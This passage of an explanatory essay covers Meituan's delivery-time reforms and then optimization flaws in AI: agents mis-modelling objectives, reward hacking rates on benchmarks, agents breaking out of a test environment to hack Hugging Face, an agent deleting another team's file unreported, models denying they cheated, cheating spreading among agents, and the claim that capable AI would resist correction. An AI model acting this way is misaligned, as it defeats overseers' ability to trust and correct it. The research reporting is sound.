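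In July 2021, seven government departments issued a guideline telling all food delivery platforms to relax delivery times, pay riders at least the local minimum wage and stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assess them (Xinhua, *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers*, 2021). Sheehan and Du trace the guideline to the *Renwu* article and the public anger that followed (*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, 2022). An employee at one of the two big platforms told them that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

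That September, Meituan explained that it made four estimates for every delivery and used the longest as the deadline. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) lists them:

- a machine learning forecast, based on the order and on local supply and demand
- a time that reflects the city's geography, traffic and pandemic controls
- the sum of the typical times for each step, such as cooking and riding
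- a time based mainly on distance

If the four estimates were 31, 34, 36 and 33 minutes, the rider would get 36. Using the longest of several rough estimates reverses the optimizer's curse, since the rider will usually have some time to spare. But this depends on the estimates having different errors. If they are all based on trips by riders who were speeding, the longest may still be too short.

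Soon afterwards, Seow and Zhang of AFP spoke to more than a dozen riders, who said little had changed. One of them, Zhuang Zhenhua, used to get 40 to 50 minutes for a two-kilometre delivery and now got 30. Because of a glitch, Meituan had also fined him half his fee for a delivery he made on time. The company said it put riders' safety first, built a buffer into its delivery times and let riders contest unfair fines. Both accounts of the deadlines could be true, because the longest of four estimates can still be shorter than the old deadline.

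### Working hours and fines

More than 95% of riders in a 2020 survey by a Beijing labour law centre worked over eight hours a day, and 28% worked twelve. In December 2024, Meituan and Ele.me introduced tools that warned riders about long hours or logged them off. By June 2026, Meituan's app showed a reminder to rest after eight hours of carrying orders and stopped assigning work after twelve, according to Phoenix Tech's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026), a Chinese report based on the company's statements.

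Twelve hours is a high limit, and a rider who reaches it can switch to another app. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarizes the case of Yuan, a freelance rider who died. He took orders from several platforms and rested only in short breaks lying on his scooter, so a limit on any one platform might not have stopped him from working. Riders who need the income may also resent a limit. At a meeting with Meituan in August 2026, one rider asked whether time spent waiting at red lights would count towards it, because he wanted to deliver more orders and earn more.

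Meituan took four years to end its fines for late delivery. It began with full-time riders in 2022 and tested a points system for freelancers in the city of Quanzhou in December 2024, according to the Chinese business report *骑手超时罚款退场！* (赵, 2026). TechNode reported that Meituan promised that month to finish by the end of 2025. *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026), a state newspaper article, dates the end of the fines to early 2026. In November 2026, China's official trade union federation announced agreements with 18 platforms, under which Meituan and Alibaba's food delivery service, now called Taobao Flash, dropped late fines completely.

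Riders now lose points for lateness and gain them for punctuality. Those whose scores fall too low have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time. This is more lenient toward riders who are occasionally late, but a suspension also costs them money. If a late delivery used to cost a rider half of a 6-yuan fee, a one-day suspension costs someone who earns 300 yuan a day as much as 100 late deliveries did.

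The fines seem to have done little to reduce late deliveries. *算法治理落地！* (2026), from the Ningbo news service Yongpai, reports that in some pilot cities the rate of late orders rose by about 0.8% without the fines, while complaints fell by 12%. It doesn't name the source of these figures, and they don't measure the effect of removing all penalties, because the points system had replaced the fines. One rider said that ending the fines made little difference to him because he was rarely late, and that he would prefer another five to ten minutes per delivery.

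### Stopping the clock at red lights

Meituan used to allow for red lights by estimating how long riders would wait at them. In a pilot that began in Suzhou on 31 July 2026, its app combined live data from the city's traffic lights with the rider's position and added the actual wait to the deadline. On 13 August, Meituan, Taobao Flash and JD.com's delivery service agreed to similar measures in Beijing after talks with couriers, academics and lawmakers, according to MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026). Meituan started its Beijing pilot the same day.

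Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) adds that the platforms would assume a speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour when calculating the arrival time shown to customers. A three-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at that speed. It takes about 7 minutes at 25 kilometres an hour (the legal limit for new electric scooters) and 4.5 minutes at 40 (a typical top speed for the scooters of riders *Renwu* interviewed). A later estimated arrival time should lead fewer customers to call riders to ask where their food is.

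The red-light pause changes the time used to assess the rider, not the estimate the customer sees, according to Yang Chenguang, who runs Meituan's Beijing pilot and spoke to the Economic Daily (*骑手不需再为等灯延时买单*, 2026). In Suzhou, most orders gained less than two minutes, Meituan told the Beijing News (*“红灯停表”试点征求建议*, 2026). The extension is small, but riders get it just as they are deciding whether to stop.

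Stopping still costs a rider money. Someone who delivers four orders an hour and spends half an hour a day at red lights could have delivered two more. The pause keeps the wait from counting against the deadline, but the rider is not paid for it. Meituan does reward riders for obeying the lights. In 2025 it gave out nearly 1.28 million rewards worth 70 million yuan in total, or about 55 yuan each, which is roughly what a rider earns from nine deliveries at 6 yuan. The same rider could receive more than one reward.

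### What each repair changed

| Repair | Part of the system changed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eight extra minutes | Deadline | The software could fill the time with more orders |
| Longest of four estimates | Deadline | All four may reflect hurried trips |
| Log-off after 12 hours | Dispatch | Riders can switch to another platform |
| Points instead of fines | Pay | Low scores can still cost riders work |
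| Red-light pause | Deadline | Riders don't earn while they wait |
| Bonus for stopping at lights | Pay | The bonus is small |
| Speed of 15 km/h | Time shown to customers | The rider's own deadline may differ |
| Fewer orders per trip | Dispatch | Riders may earn less if fees stay the same |
| Safety score | Dispatch and pay | It rates riders, not trips |

The evidence for fewer orders per trip comes from one Beijing team leader, Li Xincang. He told Ji that riders used to get up to 12 orders at a time and now get six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines. If this is true everywhere, it may be the most useful change in the table, because the lower number stops the software from filling extra time with extra orders.

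The safety score makes dispatch depend directly on riders' safety records. 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), a letter from Shanghai's market regulator, explains that Meituan scores riders on traffic violations, accidents and other behaviour. Low scorers get fewer orders or compulsory training, and high scorers get priority. This gives riders a reason to obey the law, but a rider given a trip that can't be finished on time legally still has to choose between being late and losing safety points.

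### What outsiders know about safety and pay

Most of the evidence that the repairs worked comes from Meituan or the state media. Meituan told the Beijing News that red-light violations had kept falling in both Suzhou pilot areas, but the report gave no figures. In Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a Suzhou rider says that nobody needs to run red lights any more. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) quotes a rider in Tianjin whose usual 30 minutes for a delivery became about 50 in heavy rain. The riders' statements are believable and specific, but riders who speak to the state media at a company's meeting may not be typical.

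More independent sources are mostly older and less favourable. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *£4,000 for a Life?* reports more than 12,000 traffic accidents involving delivery workers in 2023, three years after the promise of eight extra minutes. A critic quoted in The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* saw no sign that the platforms were using their data to give riders safer routes. Meituan replied that it used smart scooters and headsets to make deliveries safer, but none of the riders *Renwu* interviewed in 2020 had received a headset. Police or hospital accident rates from before and after the pilots, and from comparable cities without them, would be much stronger evidence than either side's examples.

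The earnings figures are also hard to compare because they cover different people at different times, so they can't show whether the reforms raised or lowered pay. Seow and Zhang gave an average of 7,700 yuan a month in 2021, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre puts most riders at 5,000 to 6,000, and Li makes more than 10,000, though he leads a team of over 110. Meituan says that some riders in the red-light pilots took more orders, but it hasn't said how many took fewer.

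### Why balancing several aims did not protect riders

Meituan's software can balance only the aims that it scores. Liang and colleagues write that couriers want to work in a safe environment, but they define no score for safety. Without a score, safety has no target to fall short of, so the updating formula never gives it any weight. According to *Renwu*, Meituan's engineers wrote in a 2017 article that they were optimizing efficiency, experience and cost.

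The company's usual tests would also have missed most of the harm. If all 12,000 accidents in 2023 had happened on Meituan deliveries, the rate would have been about one per 1.8 million orders. Detecting a 20% change in a rate that low takes roughly 400 accidents in each group, which would take about 24 days even if the test included every Meituan order in the country. A two-week test in five cities can detect a change of a third of a percentage point in punctuality but would provide almost no information about injuries. Traffic violations are far more common, so they would be a better measure for short tests, and Meituan now has the traffic-light data to count some of them.

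Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Meituan relaxed its deadlines during the pandemic. When orders surged and couriers were scarce, it tolerated late deliveries and changed the objective from delivering on time to completing the orders. In ordinary times, it had financial reasons to keep deadlines tight. Rider payments took up 74.8% of its food delivery revenue in 2019, and restaurants could switch to a station whose riders arrived faster. A platform that slowed down alone might have lost business to its rival, which is a good argument for rules that bind every platform. Riders had little power to demand such rules, and Sheehan and Du write that police detained those who tried to organize strikes independently.

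A more direct repair would be a constraint on every trip the software assigns:

waiting time + distance ÷ safe speed ≤ time allowed

Suppose three orders require six kilometres of riding and 15 minutes of waiting at kitchens, lifts and red lights, and the rider has 35 minutes. At 25 kilometres an hour the trip takes about 29 minutes, and the software may add a fourth order. At 15 kilometres an hour it takes 39 minutes, and the software would have to give one of the three orders to another rider. Meituan would then need more riders at busy times, or customers would have to wait longer. Sixth Tone describes the 15-kilometre-an-hour limit only as part of the estimate shown to customers, where it has no such effect on the number of orders a rider carries.

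## What carries over to AI systems

With AI, faults like Meituan's missing safety score can arise in two new places. People now use language models to write optimization models, and the language model may write down the wrong objective. Developers also train language models to score highly on some measure, so a flaw in that measure can affect much of what the language model later does.

### Agents that write optimization models

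*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on 107 operations research jobs. For each job, the agent gets a written brief, several data files and 45 minutes to write a mathematical model and a program that solves it. The program then has five minutes to produce a plan. A hidden checker tests the plan against the rules and calculates its true objective value.

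A plan that breaks a rule scores zero. For other plans, if the aim is to minimize cost, the usual score is:

quality = ½ × (1 + (reference cost − plan's cost) ÷ (reference cost − lower bound))

The reference cost is the cost of a plan that the researchers have verified, and the lower bound is a cost that no plan can beat. Scores range from 0 to 1. With a reference cost of 1,000 and a lower bound of 950, a plan costing 1,000 scores 0.5 and one costing 1,010 scores 0.4. A plan must score above 0.4 to pass, so it must be nearly as good as the reference.

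The best of the fourteen agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 35.5% of the tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. It found a feasible plan for about 57%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The kinds of failure are more useful to know, and more than half of the failures (54.8%) arose in the modelling, for example from a missing or misread rule.

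In one task, a city had to choose among 45 cycling projects to improve access to jobs and services. The value of a trip was supposed to fall from the first minute, and to fall faster after 20 minutes. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus gave full value to every trip of up to 20 minutes and then applied the slower rate of decline. It valued a 30-minute trip at 0.85, when the correct value was 0.35. Those two figures fit a value that falls by 0.015 a minute at first and by 0.035 a minute after 20 minutes, which would give:

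| Length of trip | Correct value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 20 minutes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 30 minutes | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 40 minutes | 0 | 0.70 |

With these values, the agent's formula would show no benefit from cutting a 20-minute trip to 10 minutes. The agent used the same formula to compare plans and to check the final one, so the check could not reveal the mistake. It reported a total of about 301 million for its plan, but the true figure was 205 million. The reference plan reached 216 million, and an agent using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched it by testing each improvement with the exact formula.

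Other agents also checked plans against their own misreadings. A factory had to fill a minimum share of every order, but the GPT-5.4 agent applied the minimum only to orders it chose to accept. It left out three orders and reported a profit of 12,306, while an agent that obeyed the rule earned 11,688. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scheduled two operations in different rooms at the same minute, although both needed the hospital's only robotic scope. It had checked each room separately and found no errors. In another task, an agent's plan passed 516 of the agent's own checks, but the agent reported an objective value higher than the proven maximum. Comparing the two numbers would have exposed the error.

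### Right answers from wrong models

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, classify the errors that language models make when they translate a problem into mathematics. One is objective substitution, which means optimizing a quantity related to the stated aim but not equivalent to it. Suppose a firm delivers chilled food and wants its longest route to be as short as possible, so that no van's load gets warm. The language model minimizes the total length of all routes instead (the figures are invented):

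| Plan | Van 1 | Van 2 | Total | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km | 20 km | 120 km | 100 km |
| B | 70 km | 70 km | 140 km | 70 km |

The firm wants plan B but gets plan A. The program runs normally and the objective is still a distance, so the mistake is easy to miss.

The researchers had 13 language models write optimization models for 484 problems, which gave 6,292 attempts. Experts found faulty objectives in only 92 attempts, compared with faulty variables in 1,126, faulty constraints in 571, and programs that did not match their own mathematics in 675. The researchers left out the strongest language models because they made too few errors on these problems to study.

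A correct answer did not prove that the optimization model was correct. For one small language model, 31.1% of the attempts that reached the right objective value still contained an error, compared with 4.0% for Kimi K2.5. For instance, an optimization model that omits a limit on overtime can give the right answer in a week when nobody needs overtime, but it may produce an unusable roster the next week.

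The researchers' error detector, also called OptArgus, gives the objective, the variables, the constraints and the program to separate AI reviewers and combines their findings. The researchers compared it with a single AI reviewer that checked all four.

| | Single reviewer | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct models that raised no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors whose exact type came first in the report | 33.9% | 40.3% |
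| F1 score for faulty objectives | 0.404 | 0.541 |

The F1 score combines the share of faults that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.541 would mean about 54% for each. A detector with that score is good enough to direct a person's attention but not to replace the person.

Faulty objectives may have been rare because the problems stated what to optimize. ORAgentBench likewise excluded tasks that depended on unstated knowledge. Boston's trouble began earlier, when the district decided what its objective should include. An agent that faithfully translated Dantzig's instructions into a model would still have prescribed 200 bouillon cubes. Systems such as TACIT may help repair a model afterwards, but only if someone notices that the plan is wrong and supplies a better one.

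### Reward hacking

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, or reward. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing what its developers intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program earned points at checkpoints, so it went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race.

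Agents with access to real computers can do more damage. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are some of the 20 models' results, including those that InternetUA reported:

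| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. As with Dantzig's bouillon cubes, nobody had written down a condition that a sensible person would assume.

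Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises that required finding a hidden code. All but one cheated, and 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

### How the remedies compare

Most remedies from operations research have a counterpart for trained AI systems.

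| Remedy in operations research | Counterpart for AI | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and satisficing | Quantilizers | Rare disasters can become more common |
| Robust optimization | Pessimism across several reward models | All the models may share a bias |
| Constraints and several aims | Written rules and constrained training | The system can still break the rule |
| Review and overrides | Checking an agent's work and records | The agent may conceal what it did |
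| Inverse optimization | Training on human feedback | Nobody can easily read the learned objective |
| Field trials and repairs | Limited release and incident reports | Some harm may be irreversible |

Much of the experimental evidence on reward models dates from 2022 to 2024. The experiments on written rules and review are from 2026.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a method related to satisficing in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*, for cases in which maximizing a flawed measure could be dangerous. A quantilizer starts with the plans that people would ordinarily make, ranks them by the measure, and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* at 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. It therefore can't choose any plan more than 1/*q* times as often as people do, which gives a guarantee:

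average harm ≤ average harm of ordinary plans ÷ *q*

In the invented shop, each on-call hour loses 5 in sales. Suppose managers' handmade rosters average 4 on-call hours, and so lose 20 on average. A quantilizer that picks from the cheapest tenth of these rosters will lose at most 200 on average, while the roster with the lowest stated cost loses 500. The limit of 200 holds even if nobody knows that on-call hours reduce sales.

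The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. If one in 10,000 of them would cause a disaster, the quantilizer's risk could be as high as one in 1,000. The factor of 10 also compounds over a series of choices. After 20 choices it is 10 to the power 20, which makes the guarantee worthless unless the agent treats the whole series as one plan. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a plan far better than any that people make, and finding such plans is often the reason for using optimization.

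Best-of-*n* sampling, a common technique, has a similar guarantee. A language model writes *n* answers, and a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, picks the one with the highest predicted rating. The technique can't select any answer more than *n* times as often as the language model would normally write it, so average harm is at most *n* times the usual level.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as such selection gets stronger. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimized answers against a small model and measured the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the large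 model's score roughly followed this curve:

true score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the language model's usual behaviour, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the true score peaks when *d* is 5 and returns to its starting value when *d* is 10. It would be best to stop at the peak, but someone who could see only the small model's score could not tell that the true score had peaked.

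### Several reward models

A developer can borrow the caution of robust optimization by training several reward models and trusting an answer less when they disagree. One method uses the lowest score, and another subtracts a penalty:

pessimistic score = average score − *λ* × variance of the scores

The number *λ* sets how cautious the method is. Suppose three reward models give one answer 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10 and 3. The second has the higher average, about 7.7, but its lowest score is 3, so a cautious developer would choose the first. Meituan's software took a similar approach by combining a courier's average lateness with the worst few cases.

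*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both methods in a setting like Gao and colleagues'. Under best-of-*n* sampling, the methods nearly eliminated the fall in the true score and improved performance by up to 70%. Under reinforcement learning, they reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour prevented it. Training several large reward models takes a lot of computing power, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposed one shared network with several separate outputs.

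Disagreement among reward models can reveal only errors they don't share. If the people who rated the answers all preferred long ones, every reward model may learn to favour length, and the variance will then be small even where the scores are wrong. Robust optimization has the same limit when the objective is missing a term.

### Rules and several aims

The simplest way to give an AI agent a constraint is to write it in the instructions. Kouremetis tried this in the hacking exercises, first telling models to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. Kouremetis then tried a stricter version, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest rules, and four cheated more when given the rules. Cheating also shifted from web searches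 to probing the test's infrastructure.

Developers can also build a limit into training:

maximize average reward

subject to average harm ≤ limit

A common way to solve this is to maximize reward − *λ* × (harm − limit), raising *λ* while harm is above the limit and lowering it while harm is below. Meituan adjusts its weights in much the same way. *λ* settles at the limit's shadow price, which a developer can use to judge whether the limit is too tight or too loose.

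A routing program checks every plan against its constraints, but a limit on harmful answers in training applies only to the average over the training examples. If the limit allows 1% of answers to be harmful, those answers could all be about the same subject. Netherlands Railways had a similar problem when a depot's average repetition was acceptable but one duty was very dull. A model can also meet the limit in training and exceed it in use. Restrictions outside the model, such as blocking its internet access, are closer to true constraints, although the agents that hacked Hugging Face got past the limits of their test environment.

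Separate measures can help people weigh several aims. Gray Swan publishes results for 17 benchmarks instead of combining them into one score. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than Gemini 4 Neon on both reward hacking and resisting requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, so a buyer comparing the two on these measures doesn't face a trade-off. Training, by contrast, usually combines aims. Maier and colleagues point out that developers train a model in several stages with different objectives, which produces a blend of partly conflicting aims.

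### Checking an agent's work

A shop manager can inspect a roster in a few minutes, but an agent's work can take much longer to review because it may involve hundreds of steps and thousands of lines of code. Agents do usually leave detailed records of what they did, which helps reviewers. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, urged evaluators to search these records for cheating and to share what they find so that others can improve their tests.

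Asking an AI agent how it produced a result is less reliable, because the agent may give a false account, which rostering software doesn't do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Even if a reviewer catches an AI agent's cheat, other agents may still copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,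 compared with 2% of the others.

Solvers don't learn to repeat a mistake from another solver's rejected roster, but the experiments show that cheating spreads among agents exposed to it. When agents work in teams, the reviewer should therefore probably remove a rejected cheat from the shared record as well as label it. The figures in the abstract don't show how well removal would work once some agents have seen the cheat.

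### Learning from human feedback

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often use people's judgements instead. Raters compare two answers, and a reward model learns scores that explain their choices. The usual formula for relating scores to choices is the one Meituan uses to predict couriers' routes, with high rewards in place of low costs. This is a form of inverse optimization, so the scores also reproduce the raters' mistakes. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the wrong answer gets a reward about 1 point higher, and training then makes such answers more common.

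Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality still declined as training moved the model further from its original behaviour, often before the first pass through the data was complete. The problem therefore comes at least partly from learning too much from limited comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

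Inverse optimization might infer that a driver would go an extra quarter of a mile to avoid a left turn, and an analyst can ask the driver whether that sounds right. In a large reward model, the learned preferences are spread across millions or billions of parameters. Developers can test the model on selected answers, but they can't read through its parameters and notice that a consideration is missing. The people rating the answers may also have no consistent objective for the model to learn. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices break the basic rules for consistent preferences, like those of the invented board member, whose two choices no single weight could explain.

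### Where the analogy breaks down

An analyst working on a routing program can compare the written objective with what the organization wants. With a trained system, the analyst also has to consider what the system has learned to pursue, which may differ from the reward even if the reward is perfect. Maier and colleagues describe a vision model that learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them and failed when the background changed. Its training objective was correct, but insects and leaves usually appeared together in the training pictures.

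In operations research this would be a kind of solver error, which analysts have good ways to detect. They can use shadow prices to prove that a linear program's plan is optimal, and run a second solver to confirm it. No comparable proof exists for how a large language model will behave in every situation it may meet.

The shop's solver can choose only the numbers of regular and on-call hours, while an agent with access to a computer may also be able to change the wage records, delete the manager's files or rewrite the program that calculates the cost. The agent's designers then can't hope to list every forbidden action, just as the electricity regulator couldn't when it faced JPMorgan's bids.

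A solver also has no model of the person who will review its plan, so it produces the same roster whether or not the manager is looking. Training, however, can reward a language model for work that merely convinces a reviewer, and a capable model may recognize when someone is testing it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, classifies 25 of them as involving both overreach and deception. Because the cases were selected, they show that such behaviour happens but not how often.

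Faults can also spread further in AI systems. A bad objective for the shop's rosters won't spoil its delivery routes, but InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Vaid found a smaller version of this. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, versus 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

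In these respects, an AI agent resembles a bidder in California's electricity market more than it does the software that selected the bids. The remedies for strategic behaviour may therefore carry over better than adjustments to an objective. Market monitors looked at bidders' actual profits, and developers can likewise examine what an agent did instead of its final score. They can also have other agents search a test for loopholes before using it in training. The comparison isn't exact, because JPMorgan's traders intended to make money and a reward-hacking model need not have a comparable intention.

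### Limit the optimization or revise the objective?

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Their argument begins with the gap between the best possible system under the stated objective and the system that training produces:

gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

In practice, a trained system falls short of its stated objective because a model of limited size can't represent every behaviour, the training data are limited, and the search stops before finding the best result. The objective is itself only a proxy for what people want, which adds a second gap between the system and their intention.

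Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematics that relates the damage to how common extreme errors in the measure are compared with extremely good results. Suppose, for example, that the true quality of candidate systems follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a test measures it accurately for most of them. One candidate in 10,000 exploits a fault in the test and gains between 100 and a million points. Developers choose the candidate with the highest score.

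| Candidates compared | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 |

When an objective function has a fault, searching harder helps at first, then mostly finds candidates that exploit the fault. Developers who knew how common the fault was could stop at about 1,000 candidates. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know how common it is in advance for a general-purpose system, because that would require a formula for what people want. They add that a highly capable system would have reason to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and that past some point people would lose control permanently. They therefore propose stopping training early or restricting the size of models.

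The first part of this argument is sound, and operations research supports it. The shop lost most when the solver pushed a small omission to its extreme. The later steps are less certain. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues call the harmful case only a "plausible default". Gray Swan's results also show that some of the newest and most capable models cheat least, so more training doesn't always mean more reward hacking. But these models come from different companies with different methods, and a test of ordinary tasks can't show what a much stronger system would do.

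The proposal is also difficult to apply. If nobody knows where optimization becomes harmful, developers can't tell whether a given limit is below that point. The limit could be too loose to prevent a disaster or so tight that it gives up most of the benefit. Adding a safety margin helps only if developers have some idea of where that point is.

The alternative is to measure the results, find the faults and revise the objective. UPS worked this way in its field tests, which revealed faults the engineers could not have listed beforehand. In the invented example, developers who examined the winners' true quality would see it drop as the number of candidates rose from 1,000 to 10,000, even if they didn't know why. They could then correct the test and start again. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) proposes a similar cycle for computer chips, in which data from chips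 in use help AI systems restate the design problem. That is only a proposal, and a chip's speed is much easier to measure than whether an AI system did what people wanted.

Use after release reveals faults in AI systems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and labels 217 of them as reward hacking. The totals are rough because nobody has verified the reports and a language model did the labelling. About 79% of all the reports describe no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, which is the kind of failure developers can learn from. Another 121 reports, or 3.4%, describe critical or irreversible harm.

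Limits and revision can work together. UPS's installers left a depot only once its results had improved. An AI developer could similarly train a model by a fixed amount, check it with measures that played no part in the training, and continue only if the true results had improved. The developer wouldn't need to know in advance where optimization turns harmful, but would need checks that the model can't pass by deception and failures small enough to survive. The case for a limit set in advance is much stronger when the possible failure is a system escaping its developers' control, because they might have no chance to correct the next version.
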